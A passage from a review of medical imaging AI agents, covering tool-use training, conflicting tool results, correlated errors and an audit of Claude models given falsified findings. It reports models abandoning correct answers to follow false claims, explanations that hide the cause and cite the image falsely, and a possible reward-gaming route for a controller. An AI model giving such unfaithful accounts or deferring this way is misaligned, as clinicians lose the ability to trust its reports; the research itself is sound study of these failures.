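The paper reports no medical test of NTEP-R. The method's list is written on the assumption that the named tool will supply the right fact, which would be a problem in medicine but not in a search for a release date. If the classifier misses the pneumothorax, a sensible call receives only the 0.3 for its aim, and the controller gets no extra reward for correctly doubting the result. Clinicians would also need to check the lists, since what counts as necessary evidence is partly a clinical judgement.

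### Imitation or reward?

Chen and colleagues trained Meissa by imitation alone, which has practical advantages. The teacher and the tools had to run only once, to collect the examples, which kept the cost low. Reward training runs the tools again on every attempt. Ophiuchus's reward stage used 30,000 questions, with eight attempts at each and 12 passes through the data, for a total of about 2.9 million attempts. Imitation also lets a developer read the examples before training and remove any that teach bad habits.

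It also quickly teaches a model how to make suitable, correctly formed tool calls. Before training, the base models of Ophiuchus and MedVista-R1 produced such calls only about a quarter of the time. A model that cannot make a valid call gets few rewards for calling, so it has little to learn from.

Both projects trained versions with each stage left out. The columns come from different benchmarks, and Ophiuchus's average includes a score for outlining lesions, so scores can be compared only within a column.

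| Training | Ophiuchus | MedVista-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| None, with tools | 47.7 | 38.9 |
| Imitation only | 58.7 | 56.7 |
| Reward only | 62.8 | 50.7 |
| Imitation, then reward | 65.7 | 63.1 |
| Imitation, self-correction, then reward | 68.1 | not applicable |

Ophiuchus and MedVista-R1 differ in which training stage works better alone. For Ophiuchus, reward alone scored about four points higher than imitation alone. For MedVista-R1, reward alone did worse than the base model without tools, which scored 54.7. The number of tools may explain the difference, since Ophiuchus has three and MedVista-R1 has 15. Lu and colleagues attribute the MedVista-R1 result to unstable exploration of so many possible actions. For both models, adding reward training after imitation raised the score by at least six points.

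These results counter the argument that imitation gives better accuracy, and MedPACT partly counters the argument that it takes less processor time. MedPACT's larger model learned without any examples in about 37 hours on a single processor, which is less total processor time than Meissa needed. But cropping an image takes almost no computation, and training would take far longer if the system had to run a CT segmenter on every attempt.

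Long and colleagues also object to imitation in principle. Every tool result changes what the controller should do next, and several different sequences of calls can reach the same evidence, so training the controller to copy one sequence rules out others that are just as good. Training by reward also avoids the out-of-date labels in Meissa's fixed examples, because GRPO uses the controller's latest attempts, which show whether a tool still helps.

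Reward training may also make it easier to add tools. Long and colleagues trained one controller only on search, then gave it a zoom tool it had never used. Its accuracy on visual questions rose from 75.0% to 82.3%, and it made fewer calls. Ophiuchus did nearly as well with MedSAM as with SAM2, though it had not trained with MedSAM. Meissa needed more fine-tuning before it called a new medical knowledge tool reliably, but the comparison with Meissa isn't quite fair, because zooming is simple and MedSAM does much the same job as SAM2.

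Neither approach, as these projects used it, teaches a controller to pass a case to a clinician. Meissa's developers discarded unsolved questions. Under a correctness reward, a group of wrong answers all receive the same reward, so the controller can't learn from comparing them. A developer could reward deferral more than a wrong answer and less than a right one, but would have to decide how large that reward should be. Because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within a group, even a tiny reward would strongly reinforce deferral whenever every other attempt failed.

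For a developer who can retrain the controller, the evidence favours training first on a modest set of examples, including plenty of direct answers, and then with reward. The correctness reward is a sensible baseline. Before training starts, any bonus, penalty or credit added to it needs checking on groups of attempts that are all right or all wrong, which takes a few lines of arithmetic. After training, it is worth repeating Cheng and colleagues' test, which measures how much accuracy falls when the tools are switched off. If accuracy hardly changes, the controller has become better at answering questions but has not learned to use its tools.

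## Deciding which tool to believe when results conflict

A controller that has learned to use its tools will sometimes get contradictory results from them. In the invented pneumothorax case, suppose the classifier returns 0.71 but CheXagent reports no pneumothorax on the same film. The simplest policy is to follow the tool with the better record. That is a sensible default, but it is wrong whenever only the weaker tool is right.

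### Why the better tool is sometimes wrong

Two tools can be equally accurate overall and still suit different patients. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* (Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues, 2026) compared two commercial tools on the same 1,707 chest X-rays, using CT scans to confirm what was there. Tool A found 91% of patients with a visible pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), while tool B found about 61%. But B correctly cleared 96% of patients without one, compared with 87% for A.

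For effusions, which tool was more accurate also depended on the kind of film. B was more accurate on standard films (89.6% against 86.8% for A), but A was more accurate on portable films, which staff take at the bedside (78.0% against 66.8% for B). This is a good reason for a controller to favour A when it identifies a film as portable.

Tools can also disagree because their developers trained them on different definitions of the same finding. In *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) trained chest X-ray classifiers on datasets from different institutions and tested each on the others' films. Some pairs of models often disagreed although both performed well, and other pairs agreed closely although both performed badly. The researchers attribute the problem more to the labels than to the images, because radiologists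 and labelling software differ over what counts as a condition such as pneumonia. They suggest treating a result as "NIH pneumonia", after the training dataset, instead of just "pneumonia".

### The gap between the best tool and an ideal selector

Suppose three tools answer the same ten yes/no questions. An ideal selector is an oracle router that chooses among tools. For each question, it picks a tool that answered correctly, if any did.

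| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | 7 |
| Tool B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | 5 |
| Tool C | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 5 |
| Majority vote | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | 6 |
| Ideal selector | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 9 |

A is the most accurate tool, but the ideal selector gets two more cases right. Majority voting does worse than A because B and C outvote it on cases 6 and 7. B and C are equally accurate, but C is more useful to the selector because only C is right on case 9. On case 10, all three tools give the same wrong answer, so comparing their results doesn't reveal the error.

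Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tool Failures*, call this difference the "Single-Oracle risk gap". Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gives a simple way to calculate it:

gap = share of cases the best tool gets wrong − share of cases every tool gets wrong

Here it is 30% − 10%, or 20 percentage points.

The gap is an upper limit on what a controller can gain by choosing among tools, and the achievable gain is often smaller. If three tools answered yes/no questions by tossing coins, each would be right half the time, but at least one would be right on seven questions out of eight. The gap would be 37.5 points, and no controller could gain any of it. Adding tools, even useless ones, can raise the ideal selector's score and never lowers it.

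Chen's experiments show how hard it can be to match an ideal selector. Among 15 language models, the best answered 92.3% of a mixed set of questions correctly, while an ideal selector would have reached 96.7%. On held-out questions, one trained router beat the best model by about half a percentage point, which could easily be chance, and another did worse than the best model. GPT-5-mini, used as a router, sent every question to the best model. These routers used only the question, whereas a medical controller can also use the image and, if it runs several tools, compare their results.

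### TEA-CXA: learning which of two tools to trust

*Which Tool Response Should I Trust?* (Huai, Yang and Li, 2026) presents TEA-CXA, a chest X-ray agent built to learn by trial and error which tool to rely on when results conflict. Its controller, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, can query two medical language models, MedGemma-4B and Lingshu-7B. It is trained with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0.1 each for correct formatting of the answer and of the tool calls. No reward depends directly on which tool's output the controller follows.

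GRPO only works if the attempts at a question differ. Without guidance, a controller might always choose the tool that gives the longer explanation, and training would never test the other choice. Huai and colleagues therefore instruct the controller to choose one tool at random when the two conflict, so that GRPO can compare both choices.

The evaluation of TEA-CXA used 618 multiple-choice questions from CheXbench, drawn from three sources. It used three-fold cross-validation, which splits the questions into three parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other two. The row for always following Lingshu was calculated backwards from the published percentages.

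| | All | Rad-ReStruct | SLAKE | OpenI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 618 | 115 | 123 | 380 |
| Controller alone, untrained | 52.4% | 55.7% | 70.7% | 45.5% |
| MedGemma | 66.7% | 60.0% | 78.9% | 64.7% |
| Lingshu | 70.2% | 65.2% | 92.7% | 64.5% |
| TEA-CXA | 73.8% | 69.6% | 95.9% | 67.9% |
| *When only one tool was right:* | | | | |
| Right choice, always following Lingshu | 56% | 62% | 79% | 50% |
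| Right choice, TEA-CXA | 63.8% | 69.2% | 89.7% | 56.3% |

TEA-CXA answered 22 more questions correctly than Lingshu, the better tool. The percentages imply that exactly one tool was right on 174 questions and that always choosing the right one would have scored 82.5%, so TEA-CXA closed a little under a third of the gap between Lingshu and that score. Training clearly mattered, since an agent that used MedRAX's method with the same controller and tools chose correctly in 57.5% of these conflicts, hardly better than always following Lingshu.

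TEA-CXA must have answered at least nine questions correctly that both tools got wrong, so some of the improvement did not come from choosing between tools.

In the remaining 36% of conflicts (63 questions), a tool gave the agent the right answer and the agent chose the other one. If it did this with the pneumothorax film, the doctor would receive a confident "no" even though the classifier had flagged the disease. On the OpenI questions, which make up most of the test, TEA-CXA chose correctly 67 times out of 119, while a coin flip would be right about 60 times on average. That is too unreliable to settle a disagreement about a patient without a person looking at the film. At the very least, the agent needs to report in its answer that its tools disagreed.

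Flagging conflicts would still miss many errors. Of the 162 questions TEA-CXA got wrong, 99 were outside these conflicts, and both tools seem to have been wrong on most of those. Huai and colleagues also don't report results from a new hospital, where the tools' relative strengths might differ from those the controller learned.

### CSRL: learning to overrule a majority

Gan and colleagues trained a similar controller, CSRL, with six tools. Three are TorchXRayVision classifiers, each trained on a different dataset, and the others are CheXagent, CheXzero and MedKLIP. The question is always whether a film shows a named condition, and the controller answers with a probability between 0 and 1. Each attempt can earn three rewards:

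- **Accurate probability.** The reward is 1 − (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the controller's probability and *y* is 1 if the condition is present and 0 if it isn't.
- **Rightly overruling the majority.** The controller gains 0.1 if it is right and most of the tools it called are wrong. It loses 0.1 if it is wrong and most of them are right.
- **Format.** A correctly formatted answer earns 0.1.

Suppose four of the six tools miss the small pneumothorax. If the controller agrees with the other two and answers 0.8, it scores 0.96 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.16. If it follows the majority and answers 0.2, it scores 0.36 + 0.1 = 0.46.

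On average, the overruling reward equals 0.1 × (the majority's error rate − the controller's error rate). Gan and colleagues argue that maximising it makes the controller as accurate as possible, but their proof treats the majority's error rate as fixed. The controller chooses which tools to call, so it could also raise this reward by calling a poor set of tools and overruling them. The larger reward for an accurate probability should discourage that.

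Training also favors films on which the tools disagree. The software counts how many of the six tools are right on each training film and most often picks films on which three are right and three are wrong. It rarely picks films that all six get right, which provide little training on conflicts, or films that all six get wrong. Average accuracy on three datasets fell from 77.8% to 75.6% without this sampling, and to 76.8% without the overruling reward.

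CSRL was trained on chest X-rays from CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, two large American collections. The table averages its results on those two datasets and on four others it was not trained on. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only when a system finds most of the X-rays that show disease and most of its positive results are correct.

| Method | Accuracy, familiar | Accuracy, new | F1, familiar | F1, new |
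|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller alone, untrained | 63.5% | 77.6% | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| CheXagent | 79.7% | 56.2% | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| CheXzero | 75.5% | 74.3% | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Best tool for each condition | 80.3% | 69.9% | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Majority vote, ties count as "no" | 77.0% | 77.9% | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| CSRL | 83.5% | 81.5% | 0.69 | 0.52 |

CSRL did best on every average and kept its lead on new data. Picking the best tool for each condition scored about 80% on the familiar datasets but 49.2% on RSNA, a new pneumonia dataset. CheXagent alone had exactly the same score on RSNA, so the rule had apparently chosen CheXagent for pneumonia because it had done well on other datasets.

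Without tools, the untrained controller reached 77.6% accuracy on the new datasets, almost as high as the majority vote, but its F1 of 0.25 suggests that it mostly answered "no". CSRL's F1 on one of the new datasets, ChestX-ray14, was only 0.30.

Three of the four new datasets, including RSNA, contain images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and one of CSRL's tools was trained on NIH films. Although the controller wasn't trained on any of the new datasets, those three aren't independent tests of how it would do in a new hospital.

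Most of the benefit came from the first few tools. Gan and colleagues limited how many tools CSRL could call and measured its average accuracy on CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and ChestX-ray14:

| Most tools allowed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70.3% | 71.2% | 77.6% | 77.3% | 77.3% | 77.8% |

With one call, CSRL had the same accuracy as CheXagent alone on CheXpert and ChestX-ray14, so it had probably learned to call CheXagent almost every time. Most of the gain with three tools came from ChestX-ray14, where CheXagent does badly and accuracy rose from 52.8% to 69.0%. On MIMIC-CXR, where CheXagent is strong, accuracy fell from 81.7% to 77.9%. Extra tools seem to help partly by compensating when the tool the agent relies on most fails on unfamiliar X-rays.

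### What CSRL does not learn

The controller gets no reward for an accurate probability unless at least one tool has responded, so a perfect direct answer can earn only the 0.1 for format. If a film shows a pneumothorax and the controller answers 0.4 after a tool responds, the probability alone earns 0.64, even though it rates a pneumothorax as less likely than not. The prompt also includes an instruction to query multiple tools. CSRL therefore trains the controller to combine tools but not to recognize when it can do without them. A developer who wants both would have to reward direct answers as well.

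The reward in *X-Ragent* gives a right answer its main point whether or not the agent called optional tools, and deducts a penalty for those calls only if the answer is right. A wrong answer therefore earns no credit for good tool use and loses nothing for making optional calls.

X-Ragent's check on whether a film is suitable for measuring also prevents some conflicts, because it stops measurements that don't apply from reaching the controller. *CXRAgent* (2025) instead looks for visual evidence for or against each tool's output and assigns that output a confidence level. This gives the controller more information than the disagreement alone, provided the check doesn't make the same mistake as the tool.

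### When agreement is weak evidence

Two tools that agree seem to confirm each other, but how much they do depends on how often they make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula. If the tools' error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

chance that both are wrong = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

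Two tools with error rates of 10% and 5% will both be wrong in 0.5% of cases if their errors are independent, and in as many as 5% if the less accurate tool is wrong whenever the more accurate one is.

Correlated errors can greatly weaken the evidence from a second positive result. Suppose two detectors each have the invented detector's 90% sensitivity and specificity, and 5% of films show the disease. One positive result means a 32% chance of disease, and two independent positives raise that to 81%. If ρ is 0.3 among both the sick and the healthy, two positives raise it only to 54%. If the second detector is a copy of the first, the chance stays at 32%.

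A correlation of that size seems realistic. Every OpenI question in the TEA-CXA test has two possible answers, so MedGemma and Lingshu agreed whenever both were wrong. The percentages imply that they agreed on 261 of the 380 questions and were wrong on 75 of those, or 29%. Independent errors would have produced about 48 shared mistakes. The correlation between their errors is 0.32.

Overlapping training data is one likely cause of such correlations. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) found that the published descriptions of MedGemma and TorchXRayVision both list MIMIC-CXR as training data. Separate datasets can also pass on the same errors. According to *Exploring Image Augmentations for Siamese Representation Learning with Chest X-Rays* (2023), the same software labelled both CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR from radiologists'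 reports. If it misreads a phrase, models trained on either dataset may learn the same mistake.

Shared training data only partly explains why tools seem to make the same errors. A blurred film is hard for any model, and a wrong entry in the answer key makes two correct tools look as if they share an error. Models with the same training can also process images differently. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained pairs of chest X-ray models that differed only in their random starting point. When they used each model to find the films most similar to a given one, models trained on diagnostic labels shared only 6 to 10% of their closest matches. But models that process images differently can still make the same mistakes, so developers have to compare the tools' errors directly.

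Buying tools from different companies may not help much either. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, studied three commercial systems that identify emotions in photographs of faces. On one dataset, all three were wrong on 15.2% of images, about four times the 3.8% expected if their errors were independent. They also found that skin-disease models were more likely to all be correct or all be wrong on the same image when the skin was darker, a difference that dermatologists did not show. Shared errors can therefore fall mainly on one group of patients.

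More accurate models can share more of their remaining errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested language models as judges of other models' answers. Three leading models from different companies were 91 to 93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, against about 0.2 for a group of weaker models. Hossain and colleagues estimate that *n* judges are worth *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. By that formula, six tools whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 provide about as much evidence as 2.4 independent tools. This is a rough guide to the strength of the evidence and doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

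A hospital can test whether two tools' errors are independent by using local films with confirmed diagnoses and comparing how often both tools are wrong with the product of their error rates. Without confirmed diagnoses, it can still catch some shared errors by asking the tools about contradictory statements. If two question-answering tools each answer yes to both "the left lung is fully expanded" and "the left lung is partly collapsed" for the same film, both have made a mistake. Gorbett and colleagues use this kind of check to set a minimum on shared error. It can't catch tools that consistently give the same wrong answer, so finding no contradictions doesn't prove that their errors are independent.

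Even tools with completely unrelated training still read the same film. Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues found that six of 26 pneumothoraces confirmed on CT weren't visible on the matching X-ray. Agreement among X-ray tools couldn't have ruled out those six, and an independent check would have required another examination.

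## False tool results and explanations that hide them

When two tools disagree, the controller has evidence that one of them may be wrong. Often it gets only one result, and that result is false. Suppose the invented film showed no pneumothorax and the controller called a segmenter to outline one anyway. The segmenter should return no outline, but some segmenters always return one.

### Masks of things that aren't there

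In *MedVeriSeg*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied segmenters that take requests in ordinary language. A language model reads the image and the request and writes a special marker, which a second program turns into a mask. These models typically learn from requests for things that are in the image, and they then write the marker whether or not the target is there. Two such medical segmenters, MediSee and MedPLIB, refused none of 3,008 requests for absent targets.

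MedVeriSeg checks whether the target is in the image, without retraining the segmenter. It compares the marker's internal representation with each part of the image. A target that is present usually produces a strong match in one compact region, while an absent one produces a scattered pattern. Software scores the pattern, decides the clear cases, and sends the mixed ones to a general model, which examines both the image and the pattern.

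| Segmenter | Valid requests accepted | False requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| MediSee | 100% | 0% |
| MediSee with the check | 90.0% | 77.9% |
| MedPLIB | 100% | 0% |
| MedPLIB with the check | 83.9% | 72.2% |

Half of the requests in this test were for a target that was present in the image. If only 10% of a clinic's requests were, 1,000 requests to MediSee with the check would produce about 90 masks of real targets and 199 of absent ones, so more than two thirds of the masks would still be false. The clinic's false requests might also be harder to spot than those in the test. Software chose most of the test's absent targets from other parts of the body, although three clinical experts then replaced the most obvious ones. A request for a pneumothorax on a normal chest film is harder to recognize as false than a request for a liver on a brain scan.

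A false mask can lead to a wrong answer when the controller treats it as proof. Chen and colleagues describe a case in which Meissa used the segmenter BiomedParse to outline "gastrointestinal tissue" in a pathology image. The tool marked an area of 121,312 pixels. Meissa treated the large area as confirmation and answered "yes", but the correct answer was "no". A segmenter that outlines absent structures also reports an area for them, so the size of a mask is not evidence that its target is present.

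Measurements can add false precision too. *MedOpenClaw and MedFlowBench* (2026) describes a failure in which an agent converted rough boxes on a two-dimensional screen view into three-dimensional coordinates, then reported lesion diameters in millimetres.

### An audit with falsified findings

None of these examples shows how often an agent gives up an answer it already had right. Giving up a correct judgement because an automated or outside source contradicts it is called a commission error. Radiologists also make commission errors when an AI gives them wrong advice. A tool call that leads an agent to make one is a harmful call.

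Liu and colleagues roughly estimated how often wrong tool outputs misled the general-image agent they used to develop ToolGate. In 309 cases, the agent was right before a call and the tool's output was wrong. The agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of these cases (13.9%). An AI model judged which outputs were wrong, and two rounds of its judgements disagreed on 35% of the calls.

Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, controlled the error directly. In August 2026 they ran four Claude models on 20 yes/no questions, chosen at random from VQA-RAD, a set of clinicians' questions about radiology images. Each test had three steps:

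1. The model answers from the image alone, with a confidence level and a one-sentence reason.
2. Software keeps that answer on record and makes a false finding available by negating the true one.
3. The model answers again.

In one version, the false finding comes from an image-analysis tool that the model can choose to call. In another, it is a quoted sentence attributed to a radiologist. Nobody warns the model that the finding may be false. The commission-error rate is the share of correct first answers that the model then changes to wrong ones.

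| Model | Right first answers | Errors after a false tool result | Errors after the same claim from a "radiologist" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 15 (83.3%) | 16 (88.9%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 6 (42.9%) | 12 (85.7%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 3 (20.0%) | 13 (86.7%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 1 (7.7%) | 10 (76.9%) |

The models differed greatly in how they handled the tool, but all four usually deferred to the opinion attributed to the radiologist. No model ever gave up its answer for the tool but kept it against the radiologist. The difference between the tool and radiologist versions was statistically significant for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, even after correcting for four comparisons. Sonnet 4.6 just missed significance, and Haiku 4.5 showed no real difference.

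Skill at reading images doesn't explain why some models were misled more often than others. Haiku 4.5 was the most easily misled, even though it had the highest accuracy without help, at 90%, compared with 72% for Opus 5, the lowest. The models were also no more careful when the false result denied a real finding, an error that can send a sick patient home. In the order of the table, the tool misled them in 87.5%, 50.0%, 16.7% and 16.7% of these cases.

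The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. Each model had only 13 to 18 eligible cases, so none of the percentages is a good estimate. One error in 13, for example, is compatible with a true rate from 0.2% to 36%. Roy and colleagues had planned to continue to 251 cases but stopped far short. All four models also come from one company. The tool was made up and returned the opposite of the right answer, whereas a real classifier makes mistakes on particular kinds of film.

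### The source or the delivery?

It is tempting to conclude that the models trust radiologists more than machines. The audit can't establish that, because it tested only two of four possible combinations:

| | Arrives as a tool result | Arrives as a message |
|---|---|---|
| Attributed to a machine | Tested | Not tested |
| Attributed to a radiologist | Not tested | Tested |

The model requested the tool's claim and received it as structured data, while the radiologist's claim arrived unrequested in ordinary prose. The models may defer to experts, or they may discount tool output and go along with whatever a user tells them. Roy and colleagues tried two other wordings of the radiologist's sentence, and the error rate stayed at 53.8% or more for every model. But both wordings still named a radiologist and arrived as a message, so this test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

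Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, tested two smaller medical models to separate the effect of a text's source from the effect of how it was delivered. They used another model to change one clinical detail in each model's reasoning so that it pointed to a different answer, then showed each model its altered reasoning under four labels. The table gives the share of answers that changed.

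| Label on the same text | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| "Evidence" | 38.0% | 46.9% |
| "A senior radiologist's note" | 26.8% | 46.1% |
| "A medical student's note" | 25.3% | 42.5% |
| "Your own earlier finding" | 18.4% | 45.9% |

Attributing the text to a senior radiologist made it no more persuasive than calling it "evidence". For LLaVA-Med, how the text was presented mattered far more than its label. The model adopted the altered conclusion 33.3% of the time when the text arrived as outside evidence, and 73.5% when software inserted it as if LLaVA-Med had just written it. For MedGemma, the figures were 55.9% and 61.6%. These results make a simple preference for human authority look less likely, though Claude models may behave differently and none of the text came from a tool.

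Tools can also return text that people wrote, a case close to one of the combinations missing from the audit. In *How to "train" a surgeon?*, guideline passages the agents had looked up sometimes overrode a correct reading of the surgical scene. A developer who tests an agent only with false classifier scores may therefore overestimate how well it will handle old reports and referral notes.

### When ignoring a tool looks like resisting it

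Sonnet 5's error rate of 20% after a false tool result is too low, because the audit counted cases as correct when the model never called the tool and so never received the false finding. This happened in seven of its 15 eligible cases. In the eight cases where it did call the tool, it made three errors, a rate of 37.5%. The same adjustment hardly changes the other models' rates. It accounts for part of the gap between the tool version and the radiologist version, since the radiologist's claim reached the model every time.

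Opus 5 called the tool in all 13 of its eligible cases, but it may have made little use of the results. That would limit the harm from false findings, but also the benefit from true ones. Roy and colleagues also ran a version in which the tool returned the true finding. Opus 5 gave the same answer with the true and false findings in 16 of 18 cases, while Haiku 4.5 did so in only four of 20. Opus 5 answered 13 of the 18 cases correctly without the tool and 12 with the false findings. Since only two answers differed between the true and false versions, it could have answered at most 14 correctly with the true findings, one more than without the tool.

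In *ToolFailBench*, Soni (2026) calls this failure "Result-Ignore", meaning that the model calls a tool but doesn't use the result. The benchmark's 750 tool tasks cover medicine, law, finance and other fields, and none include images. In each task, the tool returns a value that contradicts what the model probably remembers, and the model passes if it uses the tool's value. Haiku 4.5 ignored the result in only 2.8% of these tasks, a good score on this test, but the same readiness to follow a tool gave it the worst score in Roy and colleagues' audit. Neither test alone can distinguish good judgement from a fixed habit of following or ignoring tools. A test that could do so would need to give the model both true and false results on the same cases.

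### What the written reasons left out

In the audit, the agents' explanations would have been almost no help to a clinician trying to catch commission errors. Claude Sonnet 5, one of the four audited models, also served as the judge and labelled the reason given with each second answer. Eleven combinations of model and test version contained errors. In ten of them, no reason mentioned a conflict with the false finding, and in the other, two of 13 did.

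Depending on the model and version, between 67% and 100% of the wrong answers came with a claim that the image supported them. Haiku 4.5 did not mention the tool in its explanation for 40% of the errors that the false tool result caused.

On one chest X-ray, Opus 5 at first described the two halves of the diaphragm as having a "normal upward dome/convex contour" and correctly ruled out overinflated lungs. After receiving the radiologist's supposed opinion, it reported "loss of the normal diaphragmatic dome contour" on the same image. It said this agreed with the radiologist but didn't mention that it had just described the opposite. Anyone who read only the second answer would think Opus 5 had reached the same conclusion independently.

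Roy and colleagues also tried instructing the models to verify automated findings against the image. Errors after a false tool result fell from 83.3% to 50.0% for Haiku 4.5, from 42.9% to 21.4% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 20.0% to zero for Sonnet 5, and stayed at 7.7% for Opus 5. These drops are encouraging, but none is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The explanations the models gave for their remaining wrong answers became, if anything, more misleading. They still never mentioned a conflict, and all of them now cited the image as support, without showing whether the model had looked at it again.

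A single AI judge assigned the labels without a human check, and they cover only the short reason attached to each answer. Longer reasoning may contain more information. *Lie to Me* (2026), which gave general reasoning models misleading hints, found keywords acknowledging the hint in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only 28.6% of their visible answers. Two automatic methods for judging the explanations also gave different totals, 69.7% and 82.6% faithful. A hospital that wants to investigate errors therefore has good reason to keep the full reasoning where the supplier provides it, and to be cautious about any single percentage for honesty.

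Checks outside the controller don't depend on its explanations. Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, introduced faults into the tools of agents that work with patient records. Across nine model configurations, the agents failed 32.2% to 67.8% of these runs, on tasks they could complete without faults. Software that verified what the tools returned raised the success rate by 13.7 to 46.6 percentage points. Imaging results are harder to verify this way. A program can check a blood test by reading the record again, but rerunning a classifier that wrongly scored a film at 0.71 will usually give 0.71 again.

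### RadAgent and the misleading hint

*RadAgent* (Roschewitz, Styppa and colleagues, 2026) presents a more encouraging result from an agent that writes chest CT reports. RadAgent starts with a draft from CT-Chat, a model that generates reports directly from scans, then works through a checklist, using ten tools to confirm or correct the draft. Its controller, Qwen3-14B, takes only text as input, so all its information about the scan comes from the tools.

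For each of 1,000 scans, the researchers picked one condition and added a hint to the request, such as "I think the scan shows arterial wall calcification". They ran each scan with a correct hint, with a false hint and with none, and calculated two measures:

- **Robustness** = findings that were right without a hint and stayed right with the false hint ÷ all findings that were right without a hint.
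- **Faithfulness** = findings that changed to match a hint, where the agent explicitly acknowledged the hint ÷ all findings that changed to match a hint. Correct and false hints both count.

| | Robustness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| RadAgent | 83.7% | 37.0% |
| CT-Chat alone | 58.9% | 0.0% |

Robustness is the reverse of a commission-error rate, which here is the share of right findings a model gave up after a false hint. That share was 16.3% for RadAgent and 41.1% for CT-Chat. Both rates are far below the 76.9% to 88.9% that followed the radiologist's claim in the audit, but the two tests differ. RadAgent received a tentative suggestion about one of many findings and had tools that could contradict it. The Claude models in the audit received a flat statement about the only question they had to answer, and they had no analysis tool in that version of the test.

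RadAgent's result is therefore good evidence that working tools help an agent resist a person's mistake, but it doesn't show what RadAgent would do if a tool were wrong. RadAgent's controller can't see the scan, so it can correct a false result only by using its other tools, and it is instructed to settle contradictions by majority. After training, RadAgent mostly checked CT-Chat's draft with one classifier and by repeatedly questioning CT-Chat itself, which may well repeat its own mistake.

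RadAgent's faithfulness score of 37.0% means that when a hint changed a finding, RadAgent failed to acknowledge the hint at least 63% of the time. Roschewitz and colleagues treat the score as an upper limit because the AI judge that looked for acknowledgements made some errors. The score also counts acknowledgements anywhere in RadAgent's working, so a doctor who reads only the final report may find fewer. If RadAgent acknowledges false hints as often as correct ones, about 10% of its correct findings would become wrong without any mention of the cause, compared with 41% for CT-Chat. However, CT-Chat writes only a report, so it had little opportunity to mention a hint.

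*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes this way of measuring honesty, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An explanation can be incomplete and still describe real steps towards the answer. This is a fair objection to calling the other 63% dishonest, but a radiologist still needs to know when a finding came from the referral note instead of the scan, and an incomplete explanation can leave that out.

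A model can also acknowledge a hint and still follow it. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) asked a general model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about the colours of shapes in images with misleading marks added. It chose the suggested wrong answer in 88% of 50 scenes, and in 80% it did so without mentioning the marks. When the researchers added a misleading sentence as well, total errors rose to 98% but silent errors fell to 12%, so a measure of silent errors alone would have shown an improvement. Most of the explanations now mentioned the sentence but still left out the marks.

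Commercial models also differ in how often they acknowledge misleading input. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) added wrong hints to 100 written medical exam questions. Claude 4.1 Opus chose the hinted answer 80% of the time, ChatGPT-5 74% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, but it was no better than ChatGPT at resisting it. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint when they chose the hinted answer.

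### What a record of tool calls can prove

A log of tool calls is better evidence than an explanation, because ordinary software records each call as it happens. If the log contains a classifier call on a film and a score of 0.71, the classifier ran on that film and returned that score. An investigator can use the log to find a call to the wrong tool, a call on the wrong image, or a case like Sonnet 5's, in which the model made no call.

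A reader can't tell from the log whether the score was right or whether it affected the answer. Guo and colleagues found that 93% of the problems DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, and 96% of those Thyme solved, could also be solved by the same agent with tools forbidden or by a similar model trained without them. They then kept DeepEyesV2's calls in the record but deleted what the tools had returned. Depending on the type of task, 83 to 94% of its answers stayed right or stayed wrong, although the full record of those calls would have looked like careful use of evidence.

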